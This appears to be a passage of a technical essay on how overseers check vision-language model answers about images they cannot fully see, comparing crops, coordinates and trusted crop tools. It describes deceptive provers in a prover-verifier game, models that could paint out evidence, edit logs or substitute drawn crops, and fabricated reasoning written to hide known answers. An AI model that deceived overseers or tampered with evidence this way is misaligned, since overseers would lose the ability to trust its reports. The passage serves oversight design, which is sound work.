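# Cropped image regions as evidence for overseers who cannot see the full image

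## Overseeing answers about an image one cannot see in full

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. When asked a question about a photograph, it returns an answer, usually with a few sentences of explanation. An overseer, either a person or another model, then has to accept or reject that answer. This is easy when the overseer can see the whole photograph, but hard when the overseer can see only part of it, or none of it, and must rely on the evidence that comes with the answer.

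The answering model can give the overseer a crop, which is a rectangular piece of the original supplied as pixels. The original is the full image as the answering model received it. Coordinates are numbers that specify where a rectangle lies in the original. They contain no pixels, so an overseer who has only coordinates knows where the supposed evidence is but has not seen it.

A photograph of an instrument panel, 4000 pixels wide and 3000 high, shows two identical gauges, one for pump A and one for pump B, and a small tag saying that one gauge is disconnected. A model is asked whether pump A's pressure is too high, and it answers yes because the needle is in the red zone. Anyone who can see the photograph could find pump A's gauge, read it, notice the tag and work out which gauge it refers to. Without the photograph, an overseer could not tell whether the model had misread the needle, read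 pump B's gauge, or read pump A's gauge correctly but missed that it was the disconnected one.

### Who the overseers are

Some overseers have no image input at all. A text-only language model can judge an answer about the panel only from a description. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had such a model rule between two vision-language models that disagreed. One reason to use a text-only judge is to save the computation needed to process images. *VisionThink* (2025), which uses one in training, reports that language models were more accurate in this role than vision-language models, and that a check of 1,000 verdicts found no errors. But that judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare two pieces of text, whereas nobody has an answer key for the pump.

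A vision-language model can also serve as overseer, but the resolution and total length of its input are limited. If software shrinks the panel photograph to 1000 by 750 pixels to fit, a tag 80 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide and its lettering is probably lost. The overseer can still see that there are two gauges but cannot read the details that matter.

How much a closer view helps depends on where the crop falls. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tested models on crowded scenes with many similar objects, where they answered 39.0% of questions correctly from the full image. In one experiment, a model chose a region and then answered from it. Accuracy was 48.6% when the region overlapped well with the target and 38.6%, about the same as with no crop, when it mostly missed. Running the model twice on the unaltered image gained only 1.3 points on average, so the second attempt does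 not explain the difference. Better crops may still not be the cause, because questions on which a model finds the right region may also be easier.

Privacy rules can prevent an overseer who is able to view images from seeing the full one. The panel photograph might include a worker's face or a screen with customer records, and a rule might bar an outside reviewer from seeing either. The rule may allow no more than a crop of the gauge. A reviewer in doubt would normally ask for a wider view, but the rule may forbid that too.

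An auditor reviewing a system months later may have only its logs. If the system kept the model's text but discarded the images, the only record of a crop is the request that produced it. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sample request containing the name of a zoom tool, the four numbers 50, 100, 200 and 300, a label ("the object in the center") and an image index. With the right image, the auditor can use the numbers to recover the cropped region. But the model writes the label itself, so a request labelled "pump A gauge" would look the same in the log even if the rectangle had enclosed pump B's gauge.

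The last kind of overseer has the whole image but too little time to inspect it. An image of twelve million pixels is manageable, but a scan 100,000 pixels on each side holds 40,000 blocks of 500 by 500 pixels. At five seconds a block, a reviewer would need about 55 hours to see them all. In practice, this person will look where the model points and will know little more about the rest of the image than someone who never had access to it.

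Much of the research with human participants is about another group, blind and low-vision people who ask an app about a photograph. A crop is less directly useful to them, although they can pass it to a sighted friend or a second model.

### Where the crops come from

Most crops in a transcript, the record of a model's work on a question, were made to help the model examine the image, not to inform an overseer. Many vision-language models now work this way, which developers call "thinking with images". OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented the technique with two models, o3 and o4-mini, that could crop, zoom and rotate a user's image while reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the inner workings and has since deprecated both models.

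Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, built an open version, and its loop is simple enough to follow on the panel:

1. The model receives the original and the question about pump A.
2. It writes some reasoning, for instance that it needs a closer view of the gauge on the left.
3. It then either answers or writes a request containing the coordinates of a rectangle.
4. If it wrote a request, software cuts that rectangle from the image and returns the pixels as a new image.
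5. The crop joins everything that came before, and the model reasons on with the question, the original, its earlier text and the crop all in its input.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the model answers or reaches a maximum number of crops. On the panel, one pass might yield a crop of a gauge and a second might yield a crop of the tag, but the loop could end before the second pass.

Cropping methods differ in their details. The prompt in *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) forbids the model from answering in the same step as a zoom request, so that it sees the crop before committing to an answer. In *Simple o3* (2025), every operation starts from the original image. The tool in *Neos* (2026) accepts several rectangles at once, up to five per image and ten in total, and returns each crop as a separately numbered image that later steps can use.

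Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, write the model's whole response as a sequence:

(T₀, V₀), (T₁, V₁), …, (Tₜ, Vₜ), A

Each T is a stretch of text, each V is the visual material returned at that step, and A is the answer, all produced for a given image and question. The model writes every T and the final A, and it chooses where to crop, but it does not generate the V terms, which come from calls to the zoom tool. For an overseer, this is the most useful fact about the loop.

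Such crops are common. Zheng and colleagues trained their model with a bonus for correct answers that involved at least one zoom, which rewards zooming even when it doesn't help, as long as the answer is correct. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models of this type, including DeepEyes, called the tool on over 94% of questions. A crop's presence does not prove to an overseer that the answer depends on it, since Liu and colleagues swapped in crops of the wrong place with almost no effect on accuracy.

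### Why words alone are weak evidence

Suppose the overseer gets only the model's answer and explanation, with no crop. If the model mistook pump B's gauge for pump A's, the explanation will describe pump B's needle accurately and in detail, but identify it as pump A's.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the problem. A model was asked what time of day a photograph showed and answered noon, but the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation cited a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. The claim about the shadows was wrong, and the explanation never gave the time on the clock, which would have settled the question. A reader who cannot see the photograph has no particular reason to object to any of this explanation.

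The way developers obtain explanations can make this worse. In most of their experiments, He and colleagues had the model answer first and then explain its answer in a second prompt, so the model was defending a conclusion it had already given. *Simple o3* goes further when producing training examples. Its prompt supplies the correct answer and tells the model to write a chain of reasoning that leads there while hiding that it knew the answer. The resulting text may be true, but the fact that it moves from observation to conclusion is no evidence that the model did.

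*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) sensibly distinguishes relevance, depth and level of detail, which an overseer can judge from the text of the answers alone, from correctness, which requires the image. The problem is that readers judge correctness by relevance, depth and level of detail instead.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) studied 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly use AI image descriptions. They chose nine deliberately difficult images and asked participants to identify any claims that seemed unreliable. Given a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image and rated the description's reliability at 5.78 out of 7. More than half of their objections, 13 of 24, were that the description lacked detail. The amount of detail is a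 poor test of reliability because a model can invent details.

Participants did much better when the display combined nine descriptions, three from each of three models, and marked where they differed. They flagged 2.62 claims per image, and their rating fell to 3.93. More text can therefore help if the descriptions contain different errors. If all three models overlook the tag on the panel, all nine descriptions will include the same false claim that pump A is in trouble.

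He and colleagues measured how well people judge answers without seeing the image. They drew 100 questions from A-OKVQA, whose multiple-choice questions require common sense as well as sight, and 100 from VizWiz, whose questions come from blind and low-vision people asking about their own photographs. A small open model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, had answered half of each set correctly and half incorrectly. Participants read the question, the answer and the explanation, but did not see the image, and marked the answer correct, incorrect or unsure. Each person judged ten answers, five of them wrong, without knowing the proportion. Thirty people took part for each combination of collection and condition, giving 300 judgments per combination. The researchers paid ten cents for a right judgment and deducted ten for a wrong one, and they blocked responses until participants had had time to read the explanation.

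| What participants saw | Accuracy when not unsure | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, explanation only | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A-OKVQA, explanation and random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| A-OKVQA, explanation and quality score | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| VizWiz, explanation only | 59.4% | 55.3% | 20.0% |

Accepting every answer would have scored 50%, about nine points less than people scored with the explanations. The published rates also imply that participants on A-OKVQA accepted about 79% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but it was limited.

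A supplementary experiment suggests that the explanations instead made people much more willing to decide, but hardly more accurate. Participants saw the bare answer first and the explanation second. Averaged over the seven groups that judged A-OKVQA answers, "unsure" verdicts fell from about 71% to 24% once the explanation appeared, while accuracy among the remaining verdicts went from about 59% to 60%. The accuracy comparison is loose because the second figure covers far more verdicts than the first.

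The quality score in the table is the product of two measures. Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's visual details that a second model, with access to the image, confirms. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation's text supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. The product raised accuracy by 11.1 points, but participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Contrastiveness alone, labelled as AI confidence, brought accuracy to 69.1%, so the text held some usable information that people had missed, at least for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Lower acceptance of wrong answers does not by itself show better judgment. The random score cut it by ten points but left accuracy roughly unchanged, because people simply became warier.

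The exact percentages will not carry over to current systems, because LLaVA-v1.5-7B is an old and weak model and half of the answers were wrong by design, compared with about 30% in the larger A-OKVQA sample. No group was shown only part of the image, so the experiment shows how little people can do with words but not how much a crop would add.

With a crop of the gauge, the overseer of the pump question can read the needle directly instead of relying on the model's account. But the crop raises three new questions. Is it authentic, meaning that its pixels match the panel photograph at the stated location? Is it sufficient to support the answer, given that a close view of one dial may not show which pump the dial belongs to? And what does it leave out, such as a small tag just beyond its edge?

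## What a crop conveys, what coordinates convey, and what each requires

Software holds the panel photograph as an array of numbers, here called I, with 3000 rows, 4000 columns and three colour values in each cell. A crop is a block of that array:

I[y₁:y₂, x₁:x₂]

The notation selects rows y₁ through y₂ − 1 and columns x₁ through x₂ − 1. The result is itself an image, x₂ − x₁ pixels wide and y₂ − y₁ pixels high. The coordinates are just the four numbers (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂).

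A second photograph could be identical to the first except that pump A's needle points to the green zone. The gauge would have the same coordinates in both, so an overseer with only the coordinates could not tell which photograph the model saw. Crops of the gauge would show the difference in the needle's position.

Coordinates are better evidence than a crop for an overseer who has I, but close to useless for one who doesn't. An overseer with I can find the rectangle in their own copy, read the needle without relying on pixels that someone else supplied, and look around it. If the tag about the disconnected gauge sits just outside the rectangle, they will probably notice it, whereas a crop of the rectangle leaves it out.

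### The panel example in numbers

Suppose the model places pump A's gauge at (412, 300, 462, 340), on a scale that runs from 0 to 1000 along each side of the image. To get pixels, multiply the horizontal numbers by 4000/1000 and the vertical ones by 3000/1000:

- x₁ = 412 × 4 = 1648
- y₁ = 300 × 3 = 900
- x₂ = 462 × 4 = 1848
- y₂ = 340 × 3 = 1020

The crop is 200 pixels wide and 120 high, so it contains 24,000 of the photograph's 12 million pixels, or 0.2%. At three bytes per pixel, the crop takes 72 kB before compression and the photograph takes 36 MB. Each coordinate is at most 4000 and fits in 12 bits, so all four take 48 bits, or six bytes.

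The evidence needed to answer a question can occupy a tiny part of an image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the least evidence needed to answer questions about 200 high-resolution images of shops, streets, industrial sites and daily life. The marked region averaged 0.32% of the image for questions of perception and 0.63% for questions that also required reasoning. The researchers deliberately chose images with tiny evidence, so the evidence probably fills more of an average photograph.

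Now suppose the overseer has the original but reads the model's four numbers as pixel positions. The rectangle from (412, 300) to (462, 340) is 50 by 40 pixels. It starts 1,236 pixels too far left and 600 too high, and does not touch the gauge. The overseer can't detect the mistake from the numbers alone, because all four are valid pixel positions in a photograph of this size. The overseer may find blank metal and reject a correct answer, or find another dial and judge the answer against it.

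The software that cuts a crop can make the same mistake, but the overseer then receives a picture of blank metal and can see that something has gone wrong.

### Coordinate frames

To read coordinates, an overseer has to know the coordinate frame (the origin, units, image size and rotation) and the order of the numbers. Developers use different conventions. Meta's *Image understanding*, the guide for its Muse Spark model, and Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection*, which covers Gemini, both use a scale of 0 to 1000 from the top-left corner, but Google puts the vertical coordinate first. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude gives positions in pixels, measured on the image after Anthropic has resized it. *LookAnything* (2026), a paper on models that work out where people in a picture are looking, had to convert several such formats to one to compare models fairly.

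| Model | Units | First number | Pump A's gauge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 0 to 1000 | x | (412, 300, 462, 340) | Meta |
| InternVL3 and 3.5 | 0 to 1000 | x | (412, 300, 462, 340) | *LookAnything* |
| Gemini | 0 to 1000 | y | (300, 412, 340, 462) | Google Cloud |
| Qwen2.5-VL | pixels of the input image | x | (1648, 900, 1848, 1020) | *LookAnything* |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | pixels of the resized image | x | (911, 498, 1022, 564) | Anthropic |

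If the overseer reads Muse Spark's four numbers in Gemini's order, the rectangle runs from 1200 to 1360 across and from 1236 to 1386 down, which again misses the gauge completely. It is easy to swap the order because array notation puts rows first, while most box formats put columns first.

Resizing causes subtler errors in coordinates. On its high-resolution tier, Anthropic shrinks an image until neither side exceeds 2,576 pixels and it needs no more than 4,784 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. This reduces the panel photograph to 2,212 by 1,659 pixels. If an overseer applies Claude's box to the original without converting the coordinates, the box lands 737 pixels too far left and 402 too high. If the overseer converts them using the size for Anthropic's standard tier, 1,269 by 952, the box lands more than 1,200 pixels too far right.

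Scanned pages can also be affected. A page of 1075 by 1520 pixels is within the standard tier's limit on side length, but it needs too many patches, so Anthropic shrinks it to 924 by 1307. Anthropic calls overlooking this the most common cause of misaligned coordinates. Developers can avoid the problem by resizing images before sending them, or by choosing a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them.

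Some mismatches have little effect. Anthropic also pads the resized panel with blank rows to a height of 1680. Dividing by 1680 instead of 1659 moves the box up by about 12 pixels, which would still leave most of the gauge inside it.

Wrong rotation can be as damaging as a wrong scale. Phones often store a photograph sideways, with metadata that records how to turn it upright. Anthropic corrects the orientation before Claude processes the image. If the overseer's software ignores the metadata, it opens an array 3000 pixels wide and 4000 high, and the model's coordinates point to a different part of the panel.

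Looking up a model's coordinate convention is not always enough, because the model may not follow it. Harpreet, a developer at Voxel51, which makes software for inspecting image datasets, asked Qwen3.8-Max to locate a Volvo sign in a 640 by 480 pixel photograph. The prompt gave the image size and asked for numbers between 0 and 1, but the model returned (315, 112, 534, 161). Read as pixels, this box fell on the showroom windows. Read on a scale of 0 to 1000, it covered most of the sign, and its overlap with the box around the sign was about 57% (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover).

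He then repeated the question with the model's reasoning mode on. The model returned numbers between 0 and 1, as requested, but they were the earlier numbers divided by 640 and 480. It had itself mistaken thousandths for pixels, and the box still pointed to the windows. This answer would have passed a format check. When asked for a point on the car, however, the model gave a vertical position of 569 in an image 480 pixels high, an error that software could have caught. The test was small and informal, and identical requests sometimes produced different boxes, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

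A box can be misplaced even when its coordinates are read in the right frame. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) examined a medical benchmark whose 9,630 questions never specify a coordinate scale. It scored the same answers from Qwen3.5 models both as pixels and as thousandths. For the smallest model in reasoning mode, the average overlap with the correct box was 4.52% under one reading and 4.55% under the other. The model returned no readable box for about a third of the questions. Converting coordinates is worth trying when an answer seems to point to the wrong place, but it won't help if the model never found the object.

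### Advice from an adversary: FindThePlus

Even in the right frame, a model's coordinates may be wrong or chosen to produce a particular verdict. An overseer with the original image can still use them if they look at that location and judge what is there. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a small neural network could learn to do this.

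Their set-up has two networks. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and is rewarded when the verifier says yes, whether or not yes is the right answer. For an image x, a correct answer y and a message z, training minimises these two losses:

- verifier: −log p(y | x, z)
- prover: −log p(yes | x, z)

Here p is the probability the verifier assigns to an answer. When the correct answer is yes, the prover and verifier have identical losses, so the prover benefits from helping, but when the correct answer is no, the prover does best by deceiving the verifier.

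In the FindThePlus task, each image is a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing exactly one plus sign, three pixels wide and three high. In the paper's illustration, the question is whether the plus is blue. The prover sees the entire grid and sends 32 numbers to the verifier, which can process only part of the image. The verifier converts these numbers into positions for four windows, each magnified twofold, and a linear classifier uses the contents of those windows to classify the image.

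The message had no fixed meaning at first, but pictures of the windows show that it came to work like coordinates. If the image contained a blue plus, one window came to cover it, with the plus in a consistent position inside. If there was no plus, the prover directed the verifier to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered that there was none.

The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training without checking anything, by learning to recognise some giveaway in this particular prover's messages. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it both by training the prover further against it and by using an optimiser to search directly for messages it would accept. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a verifier trained with a cooperative prover, which had always argued for the correct answer.

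| Attack on the frozen verifier | Precision after adversarial training | Precision after cooperative training | Recall, both verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Messages optimised directly | 0.99 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of images with a blue plus that the verifier accepted. The paper's caption calls the precision figures specificity, the share of images without a blue plus that the verifier rejected, which is consistent with the results. The figures cannot be precision in the usual sense, the share of accepted images that have a blue plus, because some are zero, and a verifier that accepts every image with a plus must have a precision above zero. If they are specificity, the verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every image in both attacks, and the one trained with an adversary rejected all or nearly all of the images without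 a plus.

This probably happens because a verifier whose adviser has never lied does not need to look. The 32 numbers can encode the answer, and the verifier can learn to repeat it. An overseer who has only seen coordinates attached to correct answers could likewise learn to treat the presence of a box as a sign that the answer is right.

In the paper's mathematical analysis, reliable checking also depends on who commits to a strategy first. It emerges if the verifier must choose its rule before seeing the image and before the prover chooses a strategy. If the prover must commit first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If both choose at once, reliable checking is stable, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover.

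The experiment's conditions favoured the verifier. Anil and colleagues reported the best of four training runs, at the point in training when the verifier was most robust, and its performance fluctuated throughout. A stronger attack might also find messages that theirs missed. The task was easier to check than the panel example because every image has exactly one plus, so finding a blue one answers the question, whereas finding a needle in the red zone does not show whether the gauge is connected. The verifier could also always see the image, and it would have had no way to reject the false patches otherwise.

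### What a crop costs and requires

An overseer can read a crop without resolving any question of scale, order or rotation, but must be able to take in images. A person can do this without preparation. For a model, each image uses tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill input. OpenAI counts the patches of 32 by 32 pixels needed to cover an image and, for GPT-6 Astra, multiplies the count by 1.2. At the "original" detail setting, which leaves the panel photograph at full size, this gives 125 × 94 × 1.2 = 14,100 tokens. The crop needs 7 × 4 patches, or 34 tokens after rounding up. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a similar rule, with patches of 28 by 28 pixels and no multiplier. Google's *Media resolution* lists approximate token counts for each quality setting, regardless of image size.

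| Model and setting | Full photograph | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 14,100 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | about 3,000, after shrinking | 34 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 4,740, after shrinking | 40 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,564, after shrinking | 40 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 1,120 | 1,120 |

At Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5, four dollars per million input tokens, a thousand full photographs would cost $18.96 and a thousand crops 16 cents. The four coordinates written as text might take a dozen or two tokens. The crop is 12,000 times larger than the coordinates in bytes, but it costs little more to process with Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so saving tokens is a poor reason to give either overseer only the coordinates. At its default setting, Gemini uses as many tokens for a crop as for the full photograph, though a developer can choose a lower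 setting of 280 tokens.

An image can also be too large to send whole at full resolution. OpenAI accepts at most 30,000 patches per image. Its *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 by 6000 image, which needs 35,344 patches at original detail. The system rejects the image at that setting and accepts it only at one that shrinks it to 2,500 patches. A crop is then the only way to show the model any part of it at full resolution.

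The crop must contain enough detail to be legible, so the image it is cut from matters as much as its position. Pump A's gauge is 200 pixels wide in the original but only 111 pixels wide in the shrunken copy that Claude sees on the high-resolution tier, and a crop cut from that copy would be no sharper.

Even the sharper crop may be too small for some models. Anthropic warns that Claude can make mistakes on images under 200 pixels, and this crop is 120 pixels high. OpenAI advises enlarging small text. Enlarging the crop to 800 by 480 adds no information, but it may help the model read the dial, and it increases token use to only 522 for Claude or 450 for GPT-6 Astra. A slightly larger rectangle would also be safer, since Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate and a tight box could cut off the tip of the needle.

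Finally, the overseer needs a reason to believe that the pixels came from the original image. That reason has to come from how the crop was made, for instance by software that the answering model does not control, because inspecting the crop will not provide it. Anthropic says that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and should not be used to detect fakes.

### The overseer who reads only text

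A text-only overseer, like the judge in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment, needs a description of the crop. If the answering model writes it, the overseer is again judging an unsupported explanation. A second vision-language model can write it instead, but the overseer then has to trust that model. OpenAI lists incorrect descriptions and captions among the limitations of its vision models.

Suppose the describer misreads the needle's zone on one dial in ten, and the overseer accepts only answers that match the description. The overseer will then reject about a tenth of the correct answers, even when every crop is authentic and shows everything needed. If the describer's errors are unrelated to the answering model's, the overseer will also accept about a tenth of the wrong answers. It will accept more of them if the two models tend to misread the same dials, which is likely if they are versions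 of the same model.

This is a reason to use a describer from a different developer and not to show it the proposed answer. The question should be neutral, such as "What value does the needle show, and what colour is the zone behind it?" If the describer were asked to confirm that pump A's pressure is too high, its answer would depend on the assumption that the dial belongs to pump A, which the crop may not show.

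A text-only overseer can use arithmetic on the coordinates to check a model's claims. If the model says that pump A's gauge is to the left of pump B's, the coordinates should place the box for A's gauge to the left of the box for B's. If the model gives the same box for both gauges, at least one box is wrong. Such checks can expose a contradiction in the model's account, but a consistent account may still be false.

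### What to send together

Since a crop and coordinates fail in different ways, and since the coordinates add almost nothing to the cost, an answering system should send both, with enough information to interpret them. For the panel, that means:

- the crop, 200 by 120 pixels, before any enlargement
- the coordinates (1648, 900, 1848, 1020), marked as pixels from the top-left corner with x first
- the size of the original, 4000 by 3000, measured with the image upright
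- an identifier of the original, such as a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents

An auditor can use the identifier to retrieve the photograph from storage, then cut the same rectangle and compare it with the crop. An overseer without the photograph can still check that the crop's width is x₂ − x₁ and its height is y₂ − y₁. A crop of 50 by 40 pixels would suggest that the software had treated coordinates in thousandths as pixels.

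All of this should be in the text of the message. Image metadata can hold these details, but Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not process metadata, so a model acting as overseer would receive the crop without the information needed to locate it in the full image.

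## Crops cut by a trusted tool and crops drawn by a model

A model that can draw images could produce a convincing picture of pump A's gauge and attach the right coordinates and hash to it. A trusted crop tool guards against this because it is software outside the model's control that cuts the requested rectangle from the stored original.

### The trusted path

For the panel photograph, the path has five steps:

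1. The system stores the photograph before the model sees it and computes its hash. The overseer has to trust whoever supplied the file, because a hash identifies a file without showing that it is the right one. If someone uploads last month's photograph, every crop will accurately show last month's reading.
2. The model requests the rectangle (1648, 900, 1848, 1020). The crop's integrity does not depend on the model's honesty here. If the model asks for pump B's gauge or a patch of blank metal, the overseer gets an authentic crop of the wrong thing.
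3. The tool opens the stored photograph at full size and cuts the rectangle. The overseer has to trust that the tool reads the right file in the right coordinate frame, and that the model cannot write to that file. A model with write access could paint out the tag and then request a crop of the altered photograph. Recomputing the hash just before the cut would catch this.
4. The tool records the hash of the original, the rectangle requested, the rectangle actually cut, any processing, and a hash of the result. The two rectangles can differ if the request runs past the edge of the photograph. The overseer has to trust that the model cannot edit this log, since a log with a deleted entry may look perfectly normal.
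5. The tool sends the crop straight to the overseer, as well as returning it to the model. If the model passes the crop on instead, it can substitute a drawing or a description.

A less obvious weakness of step 3 is that the model may be able to choose which image to cut from. The zoom tool in *MuSEAgent* (2026), a system that gives a model a set of image tools, takes an image identifier as well as a rectangle. By that point, a conversation may contain images that the model has altered or drawn. A tool that serves an overseer should accept only the original, or record which image it used.

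The last step matters even when the model is not deceptive. Zhao and colleagues replaced models' first crops with random ones that did not contain the object in question, and DeepEyes reported the object as present in 98.8% of them. CodeV, which was rewarded in training for zooming into the right region, made the opposite error and reported the object as absent in 87.9% of the crops that did contain it. An overseer would learn very little about a crop from either model's account of it.

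Current products provide part of what trusted cropping requires. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes how Claude operates a desktop through 17 tools, including ones for taking screenshots and zooming. The developer's application runs every call in an environment the developer controls, so Claude never cuts the image itself. Anthropic also publishes a worked example that gives Claude Fable 5 a zoom tool, built with the Python image library Pillow, for reading tiny print on a chart.

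In both cases the result goes back to the model, so a developer who wants an overseer to see it has to send a second copy. With a live desktop, the application also has to save the full screenshot, because the screen may change before anyone checks.

All of this assumes that the overseer trusts whoever runs the tool. Otherwise, the overseer would need stronger evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that the crop came from the original image.

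### Crops that a model draws

A generated crop is an image that a model draws and presents as part of the original. In many image generators, an encoder compresses the input image into a smaller grid of numbers, the model produces a new grid, and a decoder turns that grid back into pixels. The decoder therefore produces every pixel of the output, including those in areas the model was meant to leave alone. *Agent Banana* (2026), a paper on image editing, describes how this makes the supposedly untouched regions drift, over several rounds of edits, towards textures the generator tends to produce, while each result can still look realistic.

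An image model asked to enlarge pump A's gauge might return a crisp dial with a legible serial number, even if the last digit is only a smudge in the original. The model has to draw something in that spot, and a sharp 3 looks more natural on a dial than a smudge does. It can therefore invent a digit without intending to mislead anyone.

Some researchers want models to reason with images of this kind. In *Thinking with Generated Images*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models to draw intermediate pictures before a final one. In one procedure, the model draws each object in a prompt separately and then combines them. In the other, it draws a picture, criticises it in writing and draws it again. Performance on complex prompts with several objects rose from 38% to as much as 57%. The task was to create images, so there was no original to misrepresent. But the paper also proposes that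 forensic analysts could use the method to reconstruct crime scenes, where people could mistake a detail the model invented for recorded evidence.

In *Reversing the Flow* (2026), a model first generates an "enhanced" version of its input image, then answers with both versions in view. This may well help the model, which can still consult the original. An overseer who received only the enhanced version would see the model's interpretation of the image, which is about as good as evidence as a written description from the model, but considerably more persuasive.

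### How exactly generators reproduce an image

The easiest test is to encode an image and decode it again, with no generation in between. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, did this in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) with about 3,000 pieces of document pages. Each piece was 256 by 256 pixels, and an English character took up roughly 10 by 10 pixels. The team ran the same text-recognition software on each image before and after and scored the match from 0 to 1.

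The team's own encoder-decoder pair scored highest of the 23, at 0.962. One from the widely used generator FLUX.1 scored 0.955, the one from the team's earlier Qwen-Image scored 0.907, and the worst scored 0.04. FLUX.1's encoder compresses the 196,608 colour values of such an image into 16,384 numbers, so some loss is unsurprising.

Even at the top score of 96.2%, a ten-character serial number would come through intact only about 68% of the time, if the score is treated as each character's chance of surviving and errors are independent. This estimate is rough, because the score also counts spacing differences introduced by the recognition software, and larger characters should survive better. Measures of overall picture quality are poor at detecting such errors. In the team's example, changing "orange" to "orango" barely affects the usual pixel-based score.

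Getting an editing model to change nothing is slightly harder. *ACEdit* (2026) shows that FLUX.2 Klein shifts colours and loses detail when repeatedly instructed to "keep the image as is". *Déjà-VAE* (2026) reports ten rounds of such edits on 120 images. With one unmodified editor, the average colour difference from the input reached 18.7 on a scale where people begin to notice a difference at about 2. A single generated crop would drift much less.

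Editing one part of an image also disturbs the rest. In *Edit Fidelity Field*, Li and Ye (2026) had Qwen-Image-Edit change one piece of text in each of 50 real scenes, then examined the text regions it should have left alone. By their criteria, 94% of those regions had changed. In one case, they told the model to change the main sign on a motorway gantry, and it also erased a smaller exit sign.

Li and Ye counted a region toward the 94% if its wording changed or if its pixels differed beyond a threshold, equivalent to a typical error of about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255, so the figure does not mean that nearly all the wording changed. Still, the average region's error was roughly 19 levels, well above that threshold. They reduced the rate to 25% by copying the original's pixels back over text that was supposed to stay the same.

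Results for dense documents are similar. In *VDE Bench* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seven open editing models made 3,506 edits to document pages. The best model scored 0.90 and the worst 0.20 for character similarity across the full page, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended result. These scores include mistakes in the requested edit, so they do not measure damage to the surrounding text alone.

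*Faithful Where You Look* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing zooming. Wang gave four video generators photographs of 48 Tokyo shopfronts and had them produce short clips of the same places. Each prompt named one shop sign, prohibited new readable text, and asked the generator to leave text blurred if it could not preserve it exactly. For comparison, Wang used ordinary software to zoom in and out of the photographs, which is close to what a trusted crop tool does.

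| | Fidelity of the named sign (1 is perfect) | Other text regions with no counterpart in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 0.996 | 1.6% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.930 | 35.8% |
| Seedance 2.0-mini | 0.903 | 50.4% |
| Wan 3.0 | 0.941 | 42.4% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.928 | 54.1% |

The software's 1.6% is one region out of 63, and comes from errors in the measure, since the software cannot invent text. Its fidelity figure comes from a separate zoom into the panorama behind each photograph. The generators' true rates are probably higher than those in the table. Two people who did not know which images were generated agreed that 90 to 100% of the flagged regions were fabricated, but they said the same of 25 to 55% of the regions that had passed. However, Wang could score only the parts of a clip that the photograph covered and the software could track.

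The generators rarely altered legible text. Across all rounds, the raters found changed characters in only two regions, both away from the named sign. Nearly all the fabrication was new text, or shapes resembling text, where the photograph had no text or was too blurred to read.

That pattern is awkward for an overseer, who usually wants a closer view because the detail is too small to make out. It also defeats the obvious spot check of comparing a generated crop with lettering that is already legible in an overview. The lettering will probably match, but that is little evidence that the serial number underneath is correct.

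Automatic checks can fail too. Wang's first measure compared strings of recognised text and discarded any that the software read with low confidence. These included most of the invented text, so the measure missed it.

None of these experiments tested whether a generator could reproduce a specified rectangle of a photograph, and a model trained for that task might do better. But the overseer would still need the original, or a crop from a trusted tool, to check whether a particular reproduction was accurate.

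### Between a plain crop and a drawing

Many tools do more than cut. Google's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* describes a model that writes and runs Python code to crop, rotate or annotate an image. A single line is enough for an honest crop with Pillow:

`photo.crop((1648, 900, 1848, 1020))`

But a second line could paste in pump B's dial or colour the background red, so an image produced by code is not guaranteed to match the original's pixels. An auditor can read the code and rerun it on a clean copy of the photograph, though this takes time and some skill. It is simpler to let the model explore the image with any code, then specify a rectangle for a fixed tool to cut from the original.

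Even a fixed tool may process the crop afterwards. *MuSEAgent* has one tool that only crops, another that crops and enlarges, and a third that draws boxes and labels on the image.

| Processing | Effect on the evidence | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | moves pixels without changing them | angle |
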